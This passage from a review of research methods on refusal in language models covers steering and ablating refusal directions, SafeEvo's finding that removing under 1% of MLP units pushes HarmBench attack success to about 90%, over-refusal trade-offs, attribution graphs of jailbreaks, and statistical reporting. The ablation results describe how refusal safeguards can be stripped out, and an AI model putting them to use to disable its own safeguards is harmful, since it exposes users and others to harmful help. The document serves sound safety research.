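The reply "I can show you how" would begin with a refusal word, and "Let me stop you there" with a compliance word. Averaging log-probabilities also gives very unlikely words as much weight as likely ones. If the probability of "Certainly" fell from one in a million to one in ten million, the score would rise by ln(10)/5, or about 0.46, with no visible change in the replies. That is more than the whole range of the five target scores in one of Zhang's tests, which ran from −1.55 to −1.15, a span of 0.40.

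By default, Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Zhang's code did not explicitly turn this off. If reasoning was on, the first token would normally have been the marker that opens it, and none of the ten words would have been likely in that position. Zhang cautions that the score measures a preference between words, not the safety of a finished answer.

Even on this score, different tests gave very different impressions of the same interventions:

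| Test | Result for refusal |
|---|---|
| Does the score rise steadily with the strength of the intervention? | Yes, in all 48 runs |
| Does the intervention reach the harmful partner's score? | No, 77% to 93% of the gap remained on average |
| Does reversing the intervention make a harmful instruction score like a harmless one? | No, in all 48 runs |
| Can adjusting the strength reach a chosen average score? | In 12 to 22 of 40 attempts, 10 of which needed no intervention |

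The 48 runs cover three ways of choosing heads, two ways of computing the directions and eight splits. Someone who saw only the first row would think Zhang had found a precise control for refusal. No run reached the harmful partner's score, and none would have passed even under a looser threshold than Zhang's.

Side effects are also hard to interpret without the main effect. Zhang measured how much each intervention changed next-word probabilities on 32 unrelated exam questions. The method with the smallest side effect, about an eighth of the others', closed only about 7% of the gap, while the others closed 20% to 23%. For reference, intervening on a single head had a side effect about 2,000 times smaller still, but it reached no targets beyond the ten that needed no intervention.

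A separate check had the model write 16 tokens in reply to ten harmful prompts per split, once without an intervention and once with each of the three sets of heads. This gave 320 replies to only 20 different prompts. Sixteen tokens are enough to recognise a standard refusal, but too few to judge whether an answer is useful or whether the model refuses later. The check also used harmful prompts, while the main experiment tried to make harmless ones look like requests to refuse, so it cannot confirm that a higher score on a harmless prompt leads to a refusal. Zhang leaves evaluation on longer generated text to future work.

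### Refusal and attack success are not opposites

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal and attack success separately. They studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B before any chat training, when such models already refuse some harmful requests. In each model, they searched for a small set of MLP units that could produce refusals by itself and without which the model would comply. The sets they found contained less than 1% of the units.

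On HarmBench, removing this set cut the refusal rate to between 0% and 0.63%. Attack success rose from 48.4% to 91.2% in Llama, from 32.7% to 88.7% in Qwen and from 42.1% to 88.1% in Mistral. About 8% to 12% of replies were therefore neither refusals nor successful attacks. If Yu and colleagues had reported only the refusal rate, readers might have assumed the models complied almost every time.

The rise in attack success is stronger evidence than the fall in refusals, because damage alone would seldom cause it. Removing the same number of random units raised attack success much less. However, the search explicitly rewarded the rest of the network for harmful compliance, so the high attack success rates partly show that the search worked, though it did not use HarmBench.

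With everything outside the chosen set of MLP units switched off, all three models refused 100% of the harmful requests in another dataset, BeaverTails. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the set can express refusal on its own. But a network that refused every request would also score 100%, and the search that chose the units had no separate term that rewarded answering harmless requests. Showing that the set recognises harm would also require its refusal rate on harmless requests.

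They do report over-refusal for the training method they built on these findings, which restricts safety training to the chosen units. Compared with ordinary safety training, it lowered a harmfulness score by 63% and refusals of harmless requests by 58% on average, while keeping 99.6% of the original model's ability. Achieving both reductions together matters because a model could achieve either one alone just by changing how often it refuses. The gains look smaller in absolute terms. Average attack success fell by 2.3 percentage points with one training algorithm and 6.5 points with the other, which implies it was only about 5% and 9% under ordinary training.

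### Eleven directions compared

Hawasly and Boughorbel computed eleven refusal-related directions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, typically from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Six came from requests that raise safety concerns, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Four came from requests that call for something other than a direct answer because they are incomplete, cannot be answered with certainty, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person. The last came from XSTest and was meant to capture over-refusal, but an appendix describes it as a contrast between XSTest's unsafe and harmless prompts, so it may be closer to another safety direction.

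The cosine was 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech, 0.40 between those for crime and incomplete requests, and −0.06 between those for XSTest and incomplete requests. Sampling variation does not explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines of 0.95 or more. Ten of the eleven directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts, which would tend to make them more alike.

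Hawasly and Boughorbel tested the effects on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. The WildGuard classifier, with some manual checking, labelled the new replies as refusals or compliance. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Source of direction | Gemma, steering strength 10 | Gemma, strength 60 | Gemma, strength 100 | Gemma, direction ablated | Llama, direction ablated |
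|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95, 22 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 42, 40 |
| XSTest | 96, 24 | 100, 96 | 100, 98 | 4, 0 | 63, 49 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95, 24 | 100, 66 | 100, 97 | 45, 0 | 64, 0 |
| Incomplete requests | 94, 20 | 94, 47 | 98, 88 | 34, 0 | 46, 16 |

Hawasly and Boughorbel found nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal for every direction, and they liken it to a single control knob. The directions do look alike at strength 100, but the model refuses almost everything at that strength, and any directions that cause this will look alike.

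A fairer comparison holds the refusal rate on harmful prompts fixed. Five directions reached exactly 98% refusal on these prompts at some strength, and their over-refusal rates at that strength were 65%, 66%, 71%, 82% and 88%. The trade-offs are similar but not identical, although each percentage comes from only 100 prompts.

At strength 10, adding a refusal direction appears to cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to between 20% and 29%, which is puzzling. The replies behind the 50% baseline may have been produced or labelled differently from the later ones. Comparisons with the baseline are therefore doubtful, but comparisons between directions are safer.

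The directions differed much more clearly under ablation than under steering. In Gemma, over-refusal was between 0% and 2% after ablating any of the eleven directions, so a study that measured only over-refusal would have found no difference. On harmful prompts, the refusal rate ranged from 0% for three of the safety directions to 45% for several of the others. Ablating the direction for requests that treat the model as a person removed refusals of harmless prompts but left most refusals of harmful prompts in place. If this result holds up with a reliable baseline, it would help developers reduce over-refusal.

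Llama still refused many prompts whichever direction the team ablated, which they take as a sign of redundant routes to refusal. They also steered Llama with directions built from sparse-autoencoder features. At the highest strength, steering with the features for help with crimes made the model refuse 59% of harmful prompts and 98% of harmless ones. If they had tested only harmful prompts, this would have looked like a modest increase in refusal.

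The refusal rate also doesn't measure how the model refuses. Hawasly and Boughorbel steered Gemma with several directions and asked it either how to steal money from an old woman or why it had hit the user. The direction for treating the model as a person made it stress that it was an AI without feelings. The direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand and ask for context, and the one for unqualified advice made it add that it was not a lawyer. The XSTest direction made it mention sexually suggestive content, which had nothing to do with either question.

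All these replies count as refusals, but a model that says it doesn't understand a clear question is failing in a different way from one that objects to theft. The evidence for differences in style is one unscored example per direction, so it is only illustrative. In a simple follow-up, judges who don't know which direction was used could sort several hundred replies by the reason given.

Hawasly and Boughorbel suggest that the pattern arises because all the directions share a core of features, while rarer features add the style. In one Gemma layer, 517 of 16,384 autoencoder features ranked among the 1,000 most associated with refusal in all eleven categories. Steering with random features had much weaker and less regular effects. Some of the overlap probably arises because the categories were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts, so features absent from those prompts would stand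 out in most of the comparisons.

### A change in one behaviour that did not carry over

Testing several outcomes can also stop researchers from treating success on one as success on another. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, asked whether a less sycophantic model would refuse more harmful requests. They found a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with sycophancy in each of three Qwen3.5 models, then added its direction to the activations while training the model on sycophantic answers. The idea is that supplying the trait from outside makes the model learn less of it during training. They stopped adding the direction before testing.

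In the largest model, the method reduced sycophancy by 62.0% compared with ordinary training on the same answers, but direct refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms. Refusal fell in the smallest model, and adding random directions during training could raise refusal just as much. A paper that measured only sycophancy could easily have presented the method as a safety improvement.

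The team also tracked the quality of the replies, because incoherent replies can lower the measured rate of sycophancy or refusal. They counted repetitive and unclear replies in the total but not as sycophantic, so a model that wrote only gibberish would have a sycophancy rate of zero. At high strengths the addition did damage the replies, so a lower rate there might reflect the damage.

Wang, Zou and Wu then repeated the harmful requests with a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had weakened refusal in this setting. Selected versions of the models trained with the addition recovered some of the loss, including about 95% of it in the largest model. They present this as a conditional benefit, not as a general strengthening of refusal.

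### The cost of many measures

Testing refusal under pressure was sensible, since a user who wants harmful help may well push for it. But the team added this test after direct refusal had failed to improve, and the reported recovery comes from selected versions. Anyone who keeps adding outcomes after a disappointing result will eventually find a favourable one, even if the method does nothing. The finding would be more convincing if it held up in a new experiment with refusal under pressure as the main outcome and the training settings both fixed in advance.

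Measuring more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, even without deliberate selection. If an intervention has no effect and a researcher tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Comparing eleven directions in two models on two outcomes makes 44 comparisons, of which about two would pass by luck. The chance of at least one false positive is smaller when outcomes are correlated, as related outcomes tend to be, and researchers can correct for multiple tests.

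The effect of measuring more outcomes depends on the claim. Each extra outcome makes a false claim more likely if an improvement in any one of them counts as success, but less likely if all of them must come out as predicted. The claim that ablating a direction removes refusal specifically is of the second kind, because it predicts fewer refusals, more useful answers to harmful requests and little change in general ability.

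Side effects need a different standard of evidence from successes. A strict correction for multiple tests makes any difference harder to declare significant, so a researcher who applied it to a list of possible harms could miss real damage and report that there was none. It is better to name one main outcome and hold it to the strict standard, then report every side effect with its size and margin of error, whether or not it reaches significance. For a refusal direction, the main outcome could be the share of harmful requests answered usefully, with changes in over-refusal and general ability as the side effects.

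## Reporting failed traces, null results and uncertainty

Choosing the main outcome in advance does little good if researchers then publish only the prompts on which the experiment worked. A reader who sees a convincing explanation of one refusal also needs to know how many attempts the researchers made. Otherwise, the reader can't tell whether the method explains nearly every refusal or only works occasionally.

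### Three counts from one study

Suppose a team uses the attribution graphs described earlier to trace 40 harmful prompts through a model. Ten graphs are readable, meaning the team can describe how the model got from the request to the refusal. The team tests these ten explanations by intervening on the original model, and nine correctly predict the result.

The team could correctly report that interventions confirmed 90% of its explanations (9 of 10) or that it explained 22.5% of the prompts (9 of 40). Readers can use the 90% to judge how far to trust a readable graph, and the 22.5% to judge how often the method explains a prompt of this kind. Readers who see only the 90% will probably think the method nearly always works.

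Both percentages are also imprecise because the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for 9 of 10 and from about 12% to 38% for 9 of 40.

The 30 unreadable graphs are not evidence that those refusals work differently from the nine with confirmed explanations. If those nine explanations all describe the same mechanism, it accounts for between 9 and 39 of the 40 refusals (22.5% to 97.5%), depending on how many of the 30 unexplained refusals it also produced. The study cannot narrow this range without further assumptions.

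The counts also depend on decisions that a paper may not mention. If the team had also tested ten half-legible graphs and two of those explanations had passed, it would have confirmed 11 of 20, or 55%. If it had dropped 20 other prompts during a pilot because their graphs made no sense, it explained only 9 of 60, or 15%. The team can avoid both problems by setting the list of prompts and the criterion for a readable graph before it starts. Two people should grade the graphs separately, since "readable" is a matter of judgement.

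### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues reported this kind of denominator for their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They said their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify precisely. In the invented study, the comparable figure is the 10 of 40 graphs that were readable, not the 9 that survived intervention.

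They describe the published examples as successes and as a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. In many other cases, they could not reach a satisfactory description of the mechanism. They say the discoveries they highlight cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing, even in the successful cases.

The figure covers many kinds of prompt, including poems, arithmetic and questions about state capitals, so it is not a success rate for refusals. The rate for jailbreaks may well be lower. The graphs leave out inactive features and hold attention fixed, and both limitations made it harder for the team to explain why Haiku failed to refuse.

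To avoid fitting its explanations to the results, the team tried to run its interventions only after choosing the case studies, and it labelled and grouped the features before seeing the interventions' effects. These precautions make the confirmed explanations more credible, but they don't show how common such explanations are.

The same work shows why a failed trace is hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming poems by Haiku that the team investigated, it found features for the planned rhyme before the line began. In the other half, the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned. Similarly, when the graph for a refusal contains no harmful-request feature, the dictionary may lack that feature, or the model may not have represented the request as harmful.

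Counting failures need not take much time. Lindsey and colleagues say that when tracing works, a trained reader usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though validation can take longer. At two hours each, 40 prompts would take 80 hours.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes software that makes graphs quicker to read by grouping features according to how they respond to specially varied prompts. On two circuits for naming capitals, its simplified graphs averaged 0.53 and 0.83 on two measures of how much of the traced influence runs through features instead of error terms. Because these scores cover only two chosen circuits, they don't show what share of prompts would give a readable graph. Prakash and colleagues' results for ablating refusal features are closer to what a reader needs, because they give the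 number of successes out of a fixed list of prompts.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

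*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. Here, a dead salmon is a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, but for which a method still returns an explanation. The usual example is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Other researchers have found plausible-looking features, probes and circuits in these networks.

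In a simple first example, Méloux and colleagues fed 300 film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several patterns passed the usual 5% threshold, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect a correction would remove the correlations.

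The probe's success is harder to remove because it isn't due to chance. A random network scrambles its input but still passes on information about which words were there, and words like "dreadful" and "superb" are enough to classify many reviews. Méloux and colleagues therefore compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised versions.

| What the probe predicted | Model | Result against the randomised versions |
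|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer differed significantly |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers did better |
| Location of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers did better, by much less than they beat guessing |

On sentiment, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. The comparison with randomised models shows that a probe can reach this accuracy without using anything the model learned. It does not rule out that BERT represents sentiment, and the trained model's lead over the randomised models grew in later layers.

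The same doubt applies to probes for harmful prompts. Word counts alone separated the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, so a probe on an untrained network would probably do well on them too. Anyone who claims that a chat model has learned to represent harm should report how far a probe on that model exceeds this baseline.

A null model is a version of the system or data in which the proposed mechanism should be missing. A network with random weights is one example, but it can't refuse anything, so it is no use for testing whether a direction controls refusal. Méloux and colleagues list other ways to make a null model, including randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using a checkpoint from earlier in training. Shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" tests whether the method finds patterns in noise, while using a checkpoint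 from before chat training tests whether a direction depends on that training.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that the salmon is the easy case and that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They define an explanation as a simplified model that predicts the answers to a chosen set of questions about the network, such as "Would it refuse this prompt if this feature were off?" A researcher has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation to consider and a way to measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error, but if that error is large, none of the candidates is adequate.

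Several explanations may tie for the lowest error. Méloux and colleagues work through a minimal case that fits the earlier imaginary model, in which either of two harm detectors is enough to cause refusal. The candidate explanations are the left detector, the right detector, and both together. If researchers test each candidate by switching off everything outside it and checking that the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, all three pass perfectly. Testing more prompts in the same way will never distinguish them.

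Switching on each detector separately during a harmless prompt distinguishes the explanations. When researchers switch on the left detector, the model refuses. This rules out "the right detector", which predicts that the model will answer. Switching on the right detector rules out "the left detector" in the same way, leaving "both". In this small example the researchers know which intervention to try, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding it in a large model is an open problem. Until someone solves it, they want papers to report all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

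This is a statistical form of the identification problem that Lin and Liu raised, and confidence intervals cannot solve it. The framework also lets researchers choose questions that favour the answer they want. Méloux and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers make the choice visible.

### A test with twenty random directions

For a claim about refusal, the test is short enough to do by hand. Suppose ablating a direction lowers the refusal rate by 80 percentage points. The team then picks 20 random directions, disturbs the activations along each by the same amount, and records the drop in refusal each time. Méloux and colleagues give the standard formula for the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the direction were no better than the random ones:

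p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random directions tried)

If none of the 20 random directions matches the 80-point drop, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one matches it, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. With 20 random directions, p cannot be lower than 1/21, however large the effect. With 100, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.01.

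This is enough only if the team tested one direction. If it tried a direction at each of 20 layers and reported the best, it should correct for 20 chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. To reach that threshold, the team would need at least 399 random directions per layer, or 7,980 ablation experiments in all.

Another method needs fewer experiments, 400 in total. In each of 20 rounds, the team tries a random direction at every layer and records the largest drop in refusal. It then compares the drop at the real method's best layer with these 20 results. If the real drop is larger than all 20, p = 1/21 for the whole search.

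A low p-value does not show how large the effect is, so the paper should also report the drop in refusal with a confidence interval. The team should recompute the direction from several samples of prompts, since one sample may be unusual. If the explanation uses autoencoder features, the team should also train the autoencoder from several random starting points, because a feature that appears in one run out of five is a weak basis for naming a mechanism.

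Researchers outside interpretability also neglect these steps. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

Some of the most useful evidence about a finding is published outside the paper, after it comes out. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites a LessWrong comment in which a researcher retested a well-known circuit with a stricter method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the effect the original measure had suggested. Comments like this are hard to find and may disappear, so someone who repeats the experiment two years later may never see them.

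They also describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn the same mathematical operation. A third paper later showed that both accounts were partly right and that differences in method had made the studies impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues propose a shared online platform where researchers would post failed replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms of single experiments, and others could add to these at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into written guidelines and keep revising them. The platform's software would also track which assumptions each claim depends on and, if an assumption turned out to be false, flag every claim that relied on it.

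They want minimal guidelines that set only the requirements an experiment needs and drop any that nobody can justify. As a precedent they cite MIAME, a biology standard for the minimum information to report about gene activity experiments. They also list common pitfalls with a check for each, and several of these pitfalls have examples in the work on refusal.

| Pitfall | Proposed check | Example from research on refusal |
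|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked examples | Use random or complete samples and report negative cases | Traces chosen from the prompts that gave insight |
| Explanations that fail on wider data | Test on held-out and counterfactual prompts | Probes that miss most of a new harmful dataset |
| No sanity check | Run the method on a null model | Probes that already succeed at the first layer |
| Correlation taken for cause | Intervene | Probes presented as showing what a model uses |
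| Redundant pathways | Try several ablations | Attention heads whose removal did not stop refusal |
| Features that differ between training runs | Train several times | Features named after a single run |
| Sensitivity to prompt format | Vary templates, datasets and seeds | Directions that change with the token position read |

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors check the data and reproduce the main results without finding a problem, but then notice that the study scored components only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When they measure the gap between "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several components that looked important have no effect or the opposite effect, and the study's main claim fails.

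Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users for the platform, so it is unclear whether researchers would contribute. They hope that public records of reviews and partial contributions would help researchers' careers, as code portfolios help programmers. That depends on whether employers value such records, which the platform can't ensure on its own.

### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues start instead with a list of what to measure. Their framework has five dimensions, each with several possible measures. Lan, Oozeer and Barez worked on both proposals, so agreement between the two is not independent support.

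| Dimension | What it asks | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two across prompts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Similarity of the features found in separate runs |
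| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Share of the total effect that falls on the target behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's ability to predict the model's behaviour |

Behavioural coverage, their measure of completeness, has a built-in denominator. It also distinguishes cases that have the same average. Suppose ablating a direction lowers a model's average probability of refusing from 100% to 50%. The ablation may have abolished refusal on half of the prompts and left the others unchanged, or it may have halved the probability on every prompt. If a meaningful effect is a drop of at least 60 percentage points, coverage is 50% in the first case and zero in the second. If the minimum is 40 points, coverage is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. Barez and colleagues admit that such thresholds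 can be arbitrary, so a paper should report coverage at several. For attribution graphs, a prompt with no readable graph should count as not covered.

Specificity also depends on which control behaviours a team measures. If ablation changes refusal by 0.80, fluency by 0.10 and mathematical accuracy by 0.10, specificity is 0.80/1.00 = 0.80. Adding four more control behaviours, each changing by 0.05, lowers it to 0.80/1.20 = 0.67, although the intervention is the same. A team can therefore raise its score by testing fewer side effects, and two scores are comparable only if they are computed from the same behaviours.

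Researchers measure human interpretability by asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, with and without the explanation. Most people can guess that a chat model will refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so an explanation of refusal could improve their predictions only on borderline prompts or jailbreaks. Such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may not make sense to a doctor.

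The recommended procedure is to define the model, layers and behaviour, choose baselines, vary the seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report every result, including failures and unexplained behaviour. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and say that its measures are not the only correct ones. Few teams have the resources to do all of this for a large model. Reporting failures takes the least effort and would probably help readers most.

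### Objections

Researchers need freedom to explore, and they can't compute a p-value before they have a hypothesis to test. Méloux and colleagues therefore exempt work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies similarly, comparing their method to a microscope, which people judge by what it lets them discover. The exemption is reasonable for statistical tests, but exploratory papers should still report how many prompts they examined, for example by writing "we looked at 40 prompts and these are the best three". Giving the count makes it less likely that a later paper will cite those three as an established mechanism.

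Checklists can also create false rigour. Lan and colleagues share this worry. They describe their guidelines as aids and say that passing an audit only makes a study more credible than it was before. Their heart-attack example supports the objection, since the study would have passed a checklist that had no item about the metric. Checklist entries can become boilerplate, as lists of assumptions can, but a number is harder to fill in without doing the work. "Readable graphs: 10 of 40" is specific, and someone with access to the model can check it. A team could still pad the 40 with easy prompts, so the list of prompts has to be public or come from a benchmark.

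Publishing incentives are a bigger obstacle, because journals and conferences prefer successes, and a researcher who reports a low success rate may lose out to one who reports no rate. Psychology faced this problem and, after many of its findings failed to replicate, responded with measures such as preregistration and registered reports. In preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. In a registered report, a journal accepts a study on the basis of its plan. Interpretability researchers could adopt both for confirmatory tests. Some already publish unfavorable results about their own methods, as Google DeepMind did with its autoencoders and Quirke did with his attention heads.

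Lan and colleagues leave open how to enforce standards without stifling new work. Conferences can demand counts from authors who submit papers, but not from a company that publishes on its own website, as Anthropic did with its work on Haiku. Regulators have helped little so far. Lan and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring enough transparency for a system's users to interpret its output, but find it unclear how much that is.

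Failed traces of harmful requests may be sensitive, because a list of jailbreaks that researchers could not explain might interest attackers. But a failed trace means only that the researchers did not understand the model's response, and the model may have refused. Publishing the number of failures in broad categories reveals little, and a team can share the prompts themselves with auditors under an agreement. Outsiders then have to trust the auditors, but this is still better than omitting the failures, which lets readers assume there were none.

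### What an audit could add to a judgement about safety

Lindsey and colleagues write that if their present methods were used in a safety case, tracing many prompts without finding a dangerous mechanism could probably give only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because the methods could easily have missed the problem.

A calculation shows how modest. Say the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model contains a dangerous mechanism and that the search would find it 25% of the time if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

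(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and a search for it finds nothing. If the search would find an existing mechanism 25% of the time, the probability falls to 7.7%. If it would find one 90% of the time, the probability falls to 1.1%. The detection rate therefore matters more than the number of reassuring graphs. Tracing gave insight on a quarter of prompts, but that figure is not an estimate of the detection rate, because the prompts were chosen for study and a dangerous mechanism might be active only on prompts that nobody thought to trace.

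Researchers could estimate a method's detection rate by testing it on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Lan and colleagues recommend this and mention InterpBench, a set of 86 small networks with known circuits. A method that misses many of those circuits deserves little trust on a commercial model. Even a method that finds them all may fail on a commercial model, which is much harder to analyze because nobody planted its mechanisms or knows how they are arranged.

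Evidence of a flaw is more useful. If a team traces one jailbreak, finds that a particular step fails and confirms this by intervening on the original model, the flaw is real whether the team explained 90% of its other prompts or 5%. A low success rate limits only what the team can say about how common the flaw is. A developer can still write new behavioural tests that target the step, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed a jailbreak prompt to delay Haiku's refusal.

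*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers validate mechanistic indicators before using them as safety metrics, and avoid merging different kinds of safety evidence into one score. For refusal, that would mean separately reporting how often the model refuses, how often attacks succeed, and what share of refusals have a confirmed explanation. A developer could then see, for example, that a model refuses 99% of a test set but most of those refusals are unexplained, and test those prompts more thoroughly.
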